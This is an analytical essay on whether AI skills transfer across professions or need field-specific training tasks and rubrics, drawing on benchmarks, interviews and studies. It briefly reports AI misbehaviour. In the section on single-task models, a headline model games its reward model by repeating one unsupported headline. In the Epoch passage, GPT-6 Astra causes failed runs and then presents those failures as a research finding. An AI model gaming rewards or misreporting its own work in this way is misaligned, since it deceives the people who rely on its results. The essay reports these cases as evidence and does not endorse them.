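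Millidge argues more broadly that better data explains much of the progress that people credit to better algorithms. He points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes testing the claim by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with equal computing power. If the newer design did nearly as well when trained on the old data as on the new, he would be wrong.

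That experiment would show how much the data matters, but not whether a field needs its own data. To find that out, a developer could add a third data set, identical to the 2025 one but without the expert-made legal tasks, and test the resulting model on law.

### The case for varied training

In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why developers build so many environments if models will soon learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is broad exposure, not a complete list of skills, according to a summary, *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*. He compared it with the earlier stage in which models learn by predicting text. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from a wide range of text and could then do tasks such as linear regression.

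In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* (2025), Ross Taylor, who led work on language models at Meta, describes how such transfer might work. Training on mathematics and code taught models not to answer too early, to check their work and to consider alternatives, which helps with almost any problem. Taylor thinks critics greatly overstated models' failure to generalise, but he thinks the highest performance in another field probably needs that field's own data. He expects careful hand-made rubrics to be useful for now but unnecessary in the long run.

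Laboratories' buying habits also fit the case for variety. Kyle Corbitt, who leads a model-training team at the cloud company CoreWeave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* that laboratories prefer to have many suppliers. Five environments built by one person tend to share the same assumptions and shortcuts, so a model learns less from the fifth.

However, the comparison with text prediction is flawed because the correct next word is already in the text. A legal memo has no built-in answer to check against, so someone has to supply a standard for each field in the varied mixture. Even if Amodei is right, developers have to find out how many fields they must build before the rest take little work.

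The writer Zvi Mowshowitz largely sides with Amodei in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He thinks trained skills often work outside the tasks used in training, though less well. He also thinks developers can verify more work than it seems, by checking the parts of a task, much as they would with a rubric, and then checking how the parts fit together.

OpenAI has also widened its training. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says that its early reasoning models were optimised mainly for verifiable rewards and that the company has since moved beyond coding competitions. This doesn't favour either side, because a laboratory would add new kinds of task both to get the variety that general learning needs and to fill gaps in particular fields.

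A better test would be to keep one field, such as veterinary medicine, out of training while adding dozens of others. If scores in veterinary medicine leveled off well below a professional standard, varied training alone would not be enough.

### What does the spending reveal?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a conclusion about models from what laboratories buy. His argument has four premises:

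1. A model that learned as people do could pick up a job's skills while doing the job.
2. If such models were coming soon, there would be little point in building in skills one by one before release.
3. Laboratories are paying to build in skills one by one, such as making financial models in Excel.
4. They would not do this unless they expected models to keep generalising poorly and learning little on the job.

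He concludes that models with a human-like ability to learn are not close.

The second premise overlooks how quickly the spending can pay for itself. Building a field's scoring is worthwhile if:

extra value per month × months of use > cost

If a laboratory spends the illustrative budget of $900,000 on expert pay, and the field's own tasks make its model worth an extra $100,000 a month, it recovers the money in nine months. It should therefore buy the tasks even if it expects human-like learners in three years, so the purchase shows only that it doesn't expect them within nine months. Models also outgrow their tasks quickly, so many purchases are meant for the next model or two and reveal little about a laboratory's long-term expectations.

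The fourth premise fails for a different reason. Suppose training in other fields already supplies 80% of the improvement. The field's own tasks then add only $20,000 a month and take 45 months to pay for themselves, so a laboratory would probably skip them. But in a field worth ten times as much, the remaining 20% is worth $200,000 a month and repays the cost in four and a half months. Heavy spending on finance therefore shows that transfer to finance is incomplete, but the transfer could still be strong.

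The tasks can also keep some of their value even if developers build general learners. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* explains that the same environment can both train and test a model. A law firm would still want to know whether a model that learned on the job had learned correctly.

Patel answers two other objections himself. One is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once, before release, than to have every copy of the model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that it would not be worth building a training process for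 the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

The example is also a problem for field-by-field scoring. A model trained on pathology rubrics could learn the general features of a macrophage but not the quirks of one laboratory's slides. However many fields a developer covers, the rubrics will miss the part of the standard that is specific to each workplace.

The other objection is that laboratories need to build in only the skills required to create an automated AI researcher, which could then discover how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds this implausible because the automated researcher would lack a child's ability to learn. He adds that such a researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the laboratories must have other reasons for teaching models to make them. One obvious reason is that customers will pay for slides now.

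Forethought's stronger reply is that an automated AI researcher that knew no law might still discover a learning method that worked well in law. A network trained to play chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, could master either game. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job then recorded their work for four months, the model would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It concedes, however, that automating AI research may first require data for most parts of that research, in which case developers would still need coverage.

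The clearest evidence against Patel's inference would be a laboratory that kept buying skills in advance even though its models learned well on the job, since its spending would then have had some other purpose.

### Will better environments bring a sudden jump?

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt the leap that some people expect once laboratories replace poor environments with good ones. Redwood thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would help to sustain the existing trend rather than add to it. A company that moves more people onto environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

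OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so Kourabi and Patel (the analyst Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh) credit 18 months of gains to later training and more computing for reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle Redwood's point, because it doesn't separate the effect of better environments from that of more computing. Even progress faster than the earlier trend wouldn't settle it, since better algorithms could be responsible. A jump in performance after a company had changed only its environments would count against Redwood.

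Redwood's argument also concerns overall progress, mainly in software engineering. A single field can still improve suddenly when it gets its first good tasks, as corporate law did in the training run that Foody described. That jump matters far more to a law firm than whether average progress across fields is smooth.

Models may also start building environments themselves. Redwood guessed in 2025 that they would first have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which it expected in perhaps three years. By late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they may reach that threshold sooner. But deciding what a lease memo must contain isn't a programming job the way copying a website is, so automation will probably make the simulated office cheap to build before it makes the rubric cheap to write.

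### One model for many tasks or one for each?

Companies that train models for their own use face a smaller version of the same choice. Corbitt advises training one model on several tasks if the tasks overlap, because it will probably do better on all of them. If they are unrelated, he sees no reason to combine them, but little harm in doing so.

His team usually trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original model unchanged. Even an adapter with about 0.1% as many weights as the model can usually learn several tasks. The team mixes the tasks during training so that the model doesn't forget one while learning the next. It can also run many adapters on one copy of the model, although this makes responses 20–40% slower than building the changes into the model.

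This suggests that storing skills from different fields in one model isn't the main difficulty. Each task still needs its own scoring, and Corbitt's team usually corrects that scoring three to eight times. The team trains for 30 or 40 steps, shows the customer some high- and low-scoring answers, and rewrites the judge's instructions where the customer disagrees with the scores.

One of Corbitt's early experiments shows why the corrections matter. He trained a reward model to predict how many votes a story would get on the technology site Hacker News, then used it to train another model to write headlines. After about 100 steps, the average predicted score jumped from about 3 to about 180. The model was giving every story the same headline, about Google laying off 75% of its workforce. Corbitt fixed this by adding a second judge that gave a score of zero to any headline the story didn't support.

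That second check would work in many fields, but finding the fault took a cheap experiment and someone who read the results. Corbitt says a small run costs from a few dozen to a few hundred dollars, so his team can start again. A laboratory that finds a similar fault at the end of a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars may have to wait until the next model to fix it. Small models for single fields therefore have an advantage while the scoring is unreliable, and a developer could use them to test a rubric before adding it to a larger run.

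Corbitt sells this kind of training, but he tells companies to keep using a leading general model if it already works well. Most of his customers come to him because they need faster responses. If leading general models became fast and cheap enough for them, those customers would lose their main practical reason for having separate models.

### Learning on the job

Patel softened his position on generalisation in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He now calls it an open question whether training on enough environments would produce a fully general problem-solver. He also gives the optimists' best argument, which is that if a model could keep six months of work in its context (the text it can read at once), it might learn a job without any change to its weights.

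Patel's main doubt is about work that a model can't practise repeatedly. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but they can't argue the same court case a thousand times, and the verdict may take years. Patel thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than coding, since real websites block large numbers of automated visitors. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei had told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 15% to 65–70% in a year.

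Rubrics get around part of this problem. A judge model can use one to score a thousand drafts of the same legal argument in an afternoon, so a model can practise drafting. But the rubric is based on what experts think will persuade a court, and only real cases can correct them where they are wrong.

Patel wants models to learn from such experience after release. Keeping everything in context takes a lot of memory. By his figures, Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token, or about 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. He therefore wants the lessons stored in the weights, and one method he describes is on-policy self-distillation.

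Suppose a model is used at a law firm for a week and learns that the partners want every memo to open with the break clause. With the week's record in its context, it gives "Break" a 90% chance of being the first word, compared with 10% without the record. The model then writes a memo without the record, and at each word the training program moves its probabilities towards those it would give with the record. Eventually it writes as the firm wants without the record.

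This needs no rubric, and the model learns from every word instead of from one score for the whole memo. But it can learn mistakes as easily as good practice. Patel imagines that in late 2027 the user will give the model a thumbs up or down at the end of the week, and the model will keep what it learned only if the user approves. Customers would then do the scoring after release, instead of experts hired before it. Their approval has the same weakness as other preferences, and a client may approve a memo with a wrong notice period and not discover the error for years. Someone would still need to check the work against expert standards.

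Patel also suggests that models could build simulations of their work and rehearse in them, which he calls "dreaming". A simulated court would again need a standard for deciding which argument won.

Some of this learning already happens in narrow settings. Cursor updates its code-completion model from more than 400 million requests a day, but all of them train the same skill, predicting which edits users will accept. Corbitt says a couple of his customers train and redeploy their models continuously. He considers the problem solved in many specific cases but not in general. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years.

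A simpler alternative is to keep the model's weights fixed and rely on better written memories and longer contexts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that these will make on-the-job learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He compares it to learning the saxophone by reading notes from the last student, who had also never played before.

Video editing would be a good test of this dispute. Patel told Amodei that a human editor needs about six months to learn a client's tastes. Mowshowitz bets that Claude Opus 4.6, given the same amount of feedback and allowed to keep extensive notes, could learn to do most of the job. A client could give a new editor and a model the same feedback for six months, then judge their work without knowing who made it. If the model did as well as the editor using only its notes, Patel would be wrong that it has to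 change its weights to learn the job.

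## Will AI competence spread evenly across professions?

Models have so far improved at a similar pace across professions, but they are better at some than at others. In the broadest study of workers' ratings, newer models made similar gains in almost every kind of job, including those that benchmarks barely test. The same models did worst in law, which pays well and has many benchmarks. The study ends in 2025, when laboratories were still planning some of their largest purchases of expert-made tasks, so newer models may be improving less evenly.

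### Two predictions

If developers must rebuild scoring for each field, AI competence should depend on where they spend money. Models would improve first in large and well-paid professions, and in others only once someone paid for the tasks and rubrics. But if most of what a model learns in one field carries over to others, it should improve at nearly the same pace in professions without their own scoring.

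Both predictions are about gains. Suppose a model does 40% of lawyers' tasks and 60% of court clerks' tasks acceptably, and its successor does 55% and 75%. The successor is still worse at lawyers' work, but it improved by 15 points in both occupations. If the developer had paid for legal tasks but not for clerks' tasks, the equal gains would suggest transfer. A gain of 15 points for lawyers and 3 for clerks would instead suggest that clerks' work needs its own scoring.

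### Where the benchmarks are

AI labs rarely disclose what they spend on each profession, so benchmarks are the best public clue to where developers focus. Mercor's 2026 benchmark map shows how much American work existing benchmarks cover. It uses the O\*NET database, which lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation. The 22 tasks for lawyers include reviewing leases and supervising legal assistants.

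Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task it matched. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations but only 924 of 18,797 tasks. A covered occupation therefore has four or five covered tasks on average, and most of its work remains untested. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage, based on a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

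Mercor found that benchmarks cover occupations with larger wage bills more heavily, after allowing for whether AI could plausibly help with each task. An occupation's wage bill is its average wage multiplied by its number of workers, so a large occupation with modest wages can rank above a small one with high wages. The benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks that AI could help with, but they barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, who are similarly exposed to AI.

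The choice of benchmarks affects these figures. Mercor looked for public benchmarks that resemble paid work, require a model to carry out a task and aren't yet too easy. It also limited the number per job family, because software and research tasks dominate popular benchmarks. The limit understates the coverage of programming, and leaving out easy benchmarks excludes some tasks that models already do well. Any suitable benchmark missing from the list also makes coverage look lower. Mercor calls the results provisional, and it compared the model's tags with human experts' tags only on its own APEX benchmarks.

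Mercor also sells the expert work that would fill the gaps, so it benefits from a mostly empty map. It made an exception to its rule on public availability to include its own APEX benchmarks, partly because it can read their unpublished prompts.

The wage pattern is still believable, because other benchmark makers openly choose fields this way. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI chose the highest-earning knowledge work in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) go further and deliberately leave out government and real estate, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few valuable fields such as chip design, finance and law.

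### Benchmarks, training and competence

A profession without a benchmark may still have plenty of training tasks. Voss (2026), in *WorkPilot Performance Lifted by 112,000 AI Tasks*, describes a system called WorkFactory that generated 112,686 tasks for 612 occupations, almost three times as many occupations as Mercor's map covers. Training on them raised a model called WorkPilot from 879 to 1565 on a version of GDPval that uses Elo ratings. Elo ratings predict how often one model's work will beat another's:

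expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

A lead of 686 points means the trained model should win about 98% of comparisons with the untrained version. The result is less informative about how evenly competence spreads across professions, because GDPval tests only 44 occupations. WorkPilot could have improved just as much in the hundreds of others, or hardly at all. A trade news report is also weak evidence, and generated tasks may lack the standards that experts would have added.

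Having many benchmarks doesn't guarantee AI competence in a field either. Law and finance have many, yet Kan and colleagues describe the tasks in both as extremely difficult for current models. When GDPx appeared on 1 November 2026, the best model scored only 12% across all 11 fields. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%.

### What workers think of the results

Comparing competence across professions requires judging models' work in fields that benchmarks neglect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this for 6,648 O\*NET tasks. They wrote up to two examples of each task and had five language models, drawn from a pool of 41, complete each example. People with experience of the work rated every response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A rating of 7 or more meant the manager could use the response without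 edits.

The table combines these ratings with Mercor's coverage figures for 12 of the 22 job families:

| Job family | Occupations with benchmark coverage | Responses usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 55.6% |
| Community and social service | 10 of 14 | 61.5% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 49.8% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 55.6% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 63.9% |
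| Management | 21 of 56 | 56.0% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 55.1% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 57.4% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 62.6% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 54.8% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 61.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 64.9% |

Models did slightly worse in the families that benchmarks cover better. The correlation is about −0.5, which could be chance with only 12 families, but it offers no evidence that models do better work where coverage is higher. Across all 22 families, models scored lowest in law and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%.

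The difference between law and repair isn't mainly due to longer legal tasks. Legal tasks took people about twice as long on average (10.1 hours against 5.1), but across the whole study even a tenfold increase in length lowered success by only about 6.6 points. Part of the difference may arise because lawyers are stricter than mechanics about what they would accept. Part comes from the choice of tasks. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, so the repair score covers work such as writing up a fault but not fixing a boiler.

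Benchmark makers may also cover some work heavily because models do it poorly. They gain little from testing work that models already do well, and Mercor excluded benchmarks that had become too easy. Comparing levels therefore doesn't show which of the two predictions is right.

Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, with a few exceptions. Leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If a field needed its own scoring before models could improve, job families with few benchmarks should have fallen behind during that period.

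This is evidence for transfer, but it doesn't show which kind. The models may have carried over habits from training in other fields, or learned more from larger and better collections of text. General preference data also covers everyday questions about many jobs. The tasks favoured general ability, because each prompt limited the answer to 700 words and contained all the information needed, so a model didn't have to question a client or search a firm's files.

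### Is the gap closing?

Equal progress across fields can make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Mertens and colleagues model success in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Law is at about 0 on this scale and repair at 0.8, or success rates of about 50% and 69%. If better models add 2 to both, law rises to 88% and repair to 94%. The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 6, although it is still 0.8 in log-odds.

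Over the same period, the failure rate in law goes from 1.6 to 2.1 times the rate in repair. The gap in success rates narrows because both fields are approaching 100%, but law becomes less reliable relative to repair. The failure rate is more useful for a client who can't check the work.

Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 88–97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they consider a fast scenario. They could test whether the gap between fields is really closing by having the same kinds of workers rate the 2026 models on the same tasks. If the gap narrowed on the log-odds scale, that would be good evidence that weaker fields are catching up.

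### What the 2026 results add

The models of 2026 are much stronger, but their best-known results on professional work are averages over many fields. On the Remote Labor Index, models attempt projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. The higher score represents fewer than 40 accepted projects across 23 fields, which is too few to rank the fields reliably.

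AI's successes don't follow an obvious order of pay or difficulty. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the early ones were mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and finding data. By mid-2026, models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

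A newer model can also get worse at one measure of professional work while improving at others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, compared with 60% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also did better at reasoning about professional documents. But its rating on the Elo version of GDPval was about 45 points lower, so it would beat GPT-5.6 Sol in only about 44% of comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have been doing less work on each task rather than lacking knowledge of the occupations.

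APEX-Agents provides little evidence on whether AI competence will spread evenly across professions, since it tests only the work of bankers, corporate lawyers and consultants. A model could master all three jobs and remain poor at the work of the staff who support these professionals.

The type of task may matter more than the profession. When GDPval's first results appeared in 2025, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that models did well when a brief gave all the context, but worse in occupations that depend on relationships, unstated wishes or judgement.

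Epoch AI found a similar division in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that their colleagues do regularly and graded the results as they would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the number of tasks as 11 in *The Epoch Brief*. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

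Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard either. However, Hong and colleagues had already dropped one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a profession made up of clearly defined tasks will get capable models earlier than one that relies on judgement, even if the one that relies on judgement pays more. Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't establish that, and neither would high scores on the larger benchmarks. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and found the tasks relatively self-contained, so a model could do well on all three without being able to do a whole job.

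### Do scores in different fields rise together?

If competence transfers, a model that is better than its rivals in one field should usually be better in others. Researchers test this by asking how much a single general ability explains across many benchmarks. In its simplest form, their model is:

standardised score on a benchmark = loading × general ability + a part specific to that benchmark

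The loading measures how strongly the benchmark reflects general ability. With a loading of 0.9, general ability explains 81% (0.9²) of the differences between models' scores on that benchmark.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of leading models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks resemble paid work, including GDPval, a banking test and a programming test. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores on the four that resemble paid work.

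Creative work shows a similar pattern. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. The figure was 73.6% on tests scored by formulas and 85.5% on tests scored by language models. Language-model judges may make competence look more general than it is by rewarding similar qualities in every domain, although the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

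These results are good evidence that models have general strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show that a model is equally competent in every field. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in medicine and 10, 20 and 30 in law. Their scores in the two fields correlate perfectly, but every model scores 60 points lower in law.

Scores that rise together don't establish that skill transfers between professions. A laboratory that buys new tasks in law, medicine and finance before each release will raise all three scores, even if nothing carries over between them. Zhu's main factor closely followed models' release dates. Adjusting for the date lowered the share of the benchmarks' common variation that the factor explained from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. The benchmarks also combine several occupations or test only part of one, so they can't show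 whether scores for accountants and nurses rise together.

A single number leaves out some specialisation. Using several factors let Zhu predict 81% of the variation on the economic benchmarks, up from 77%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) among older models between scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

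Leading models still have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both fields have verifiable rewards and plenty of investment, so a shortage of scoring probably doesn't explain the difference.

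Tests of individual occupations address the question more directly. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated a synthetic benchmark for each occupation and compared models' scores with their GDPval scores in the same occupation. The average correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation's own benchmark predicted GDPval scores at least as well as a general capability benchmark. This suggests some competence is specific to the occupation, but ties counted in favour of the occupational benchmark, and only seven of the nine results were statistically significant.

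### Other reasons for uneven competence

A model may be poor at a profession's work for reasons that new rubrics wouldn't fix. For example, its original training data may have lacked relevant text, which is more likely for court clerks' work than for medicine. Expert-made tasks could supply some of the missing knowledge, but publishing a good manual could too.

Access to software is another source of unevenness. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which models can produce directly. Architects and product designers also need to operate specialised programs. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed.

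An automated judge has the same trouble, since it would have to open the 3D file to detect the fake. The Center for AI Safety adjusted such a judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge estimated that GPT-5.5 completed 17.9% of projects acceptably, compared with 6.25% according to human evaluators. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. Better control of professional software could therefore improve both the work and the scoring in design, without anyone writing new criteria.

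Physical work limits what a language model can do in a job, however good its training. A model that writes perfect fault reports may save an electrician an hour a day, but someone still has to replace the wiring. A high score on the text-based part of an occupation can easily give the wrong impression of how well the model can do the whole job.

Liability and licensing mostly affect whether people use a capable model. A hospital may forbid a model from giving advice that the model could give correctly. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found that, in every major occupational group, AI could save time on a larger share of tasks than people used Claude for. Usage is therefore a poor measure of competence. Low usage could also reduce competence later, because a developer learns less from users in professions that restrict the model.

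Developers create some unevenness on purpose. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. More expert scoring in those fields wouldn't raise the scores of a model whose filters block the task.

Comparing lawyers with legal secretaries can help separate these causes from a lack of scoring. Both work with legal text, mostly in ordinary office software, and Mercor considers them similarly exposed to AI, but their benchmark coverage differs greatly. If successive models improved much faster at lawyers' tasks than at secretaries' tasks of similar difficulty, investment in scoring would be a more likely explanation than missing text, software or physical work.

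### What feedback does the work provide?

In 2026, AI matched or beat experts at forecasting and persuasion. Both require judgement, but both can also provide a score without a rubric. A program can mark a forecast once the event has happened, for example with the Brier score:

score = (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Developers can train a model on past questions instead of waiting for future events, as long as the model hasn't already been trained on the answers.

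Researchers can measure persuasion within minutes by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, or by counting how much money they donate. These measures show whether the model persuaded someone, but not whether it did so honestly. A model trained only on these measures could learn to mislead people, so its developer would still need a standard for acceptable persuasion.

Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the summary of a conference talk, describes a general pattern in which models improve quickly where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code, and slowly where feedback is weak or late, as in planning research or making strategic decisions. Scale AI sells training data for the second group. The forecasting example suggests that late feedback is less of a problem when a field has kept a large record of past cases with clear outcomes.

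This gives a different order from the one wages would predict. A lawyer's mistake in a lease may take years to surface, whereas a legal secretary may hear within days that a court has rejected a filing, and why. If developers could collect those rejections, models might improve faster at the secretary's work than at the lawyer's. Low coverage of legal secretaries would then reflect developers' lack of interest more than difficulty in scoring the work.

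### Who would have to wait?

If developers continue choosing occupations by wages, workers in small, middle-income office occupations, such as court clerks, are the most likely to wait for competent AI. The people who depend on them would wait too. A large law firm might have an excellent AI assistant for drafting a claim, while the court that receives it has no reliable tool for processing it.

The size of an occupation can decide whether its scoring is a good investment. The occupations on Mercor's chart have wage bills between about $500 million and $50 billion a year. Suppose better scoring makes workers 1% more productive and the developer collects 5% of the gain. In the smallest occupation, the gain would be worth $5 million a year, and the developer would get $250,000 of it. In the largest, the developer would get $25 million a year.

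If a developer spends an illustrative $900,000 on expert pay for each occupation, it would recover the money in about two weeks from the largest. Recovering it from the smallest would take more than three and a half years, and by then the tasks may be too easy or out of date. The developer would probably skip the smallest occupation, even though its employers and workers would gain $5 million a year from that one-time expense.

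Transfer between fields would make the delay less severe. If recent models still improve as evenly as those that Mertens and colleagues studied, court clerks will get much of the benefit of training models in other fields. The models would mainly lack training in the standards specific to clerks' work. Clerks would also lack a good test of whether a model meets those standards, so an employer might adopt a model too early or reject one that was good enough.

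Slower AI progress in a profession isn't always bad for its workers, since they have longer to adapt before AI can do much of their job. But they can't count on that extra time, because AI might improve evenly across professions, which would leave few office jobs untouched. The delay doesn't help their clients, who are served with poorer tools in the meantime.

Public bodies could pay for work that is valuable to an occupation but unprofitable for a developer. The cheapest starting point is material they already have. *ORQA* (2026) builds tests from authoritative information about occupations, because repeatedly paying experts to write tasks for hundreds of occupations would be expensive. Such a test can show whether a model knows an occupation's official standards, but not whether it does the work well.

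Professional bodies could release old examination scripts with the examiners' marks and comments. The Polish procurement examiners' marks exposed invented legal provisions that an automated judge had accepted, and a collection of such marks could help correct other automated judges. Where a field has no examination, its professional body could pay a small panel to mark real work and explain its disagreements.

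Open collections of tasks would also help. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that the data company Snorkel AI created and researchers are preparing for release. Each task has a rubric, source files and an expert's finished work, and together they add 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. The set has at most two or three tasks per new occupation, so it is far too small for training, but a professional body could use it as a template.

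Publishing every task would make it hard to tell whether a model had learned to do the work or only to pass the test. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private. A court service could similarly remove personal details from its rejected filings, release the older ones for training and keep the recent ones for testing. It could then publish separate results for clerks, secretaries and lawyers, so that a good average didn't hide a poor score for one profession.
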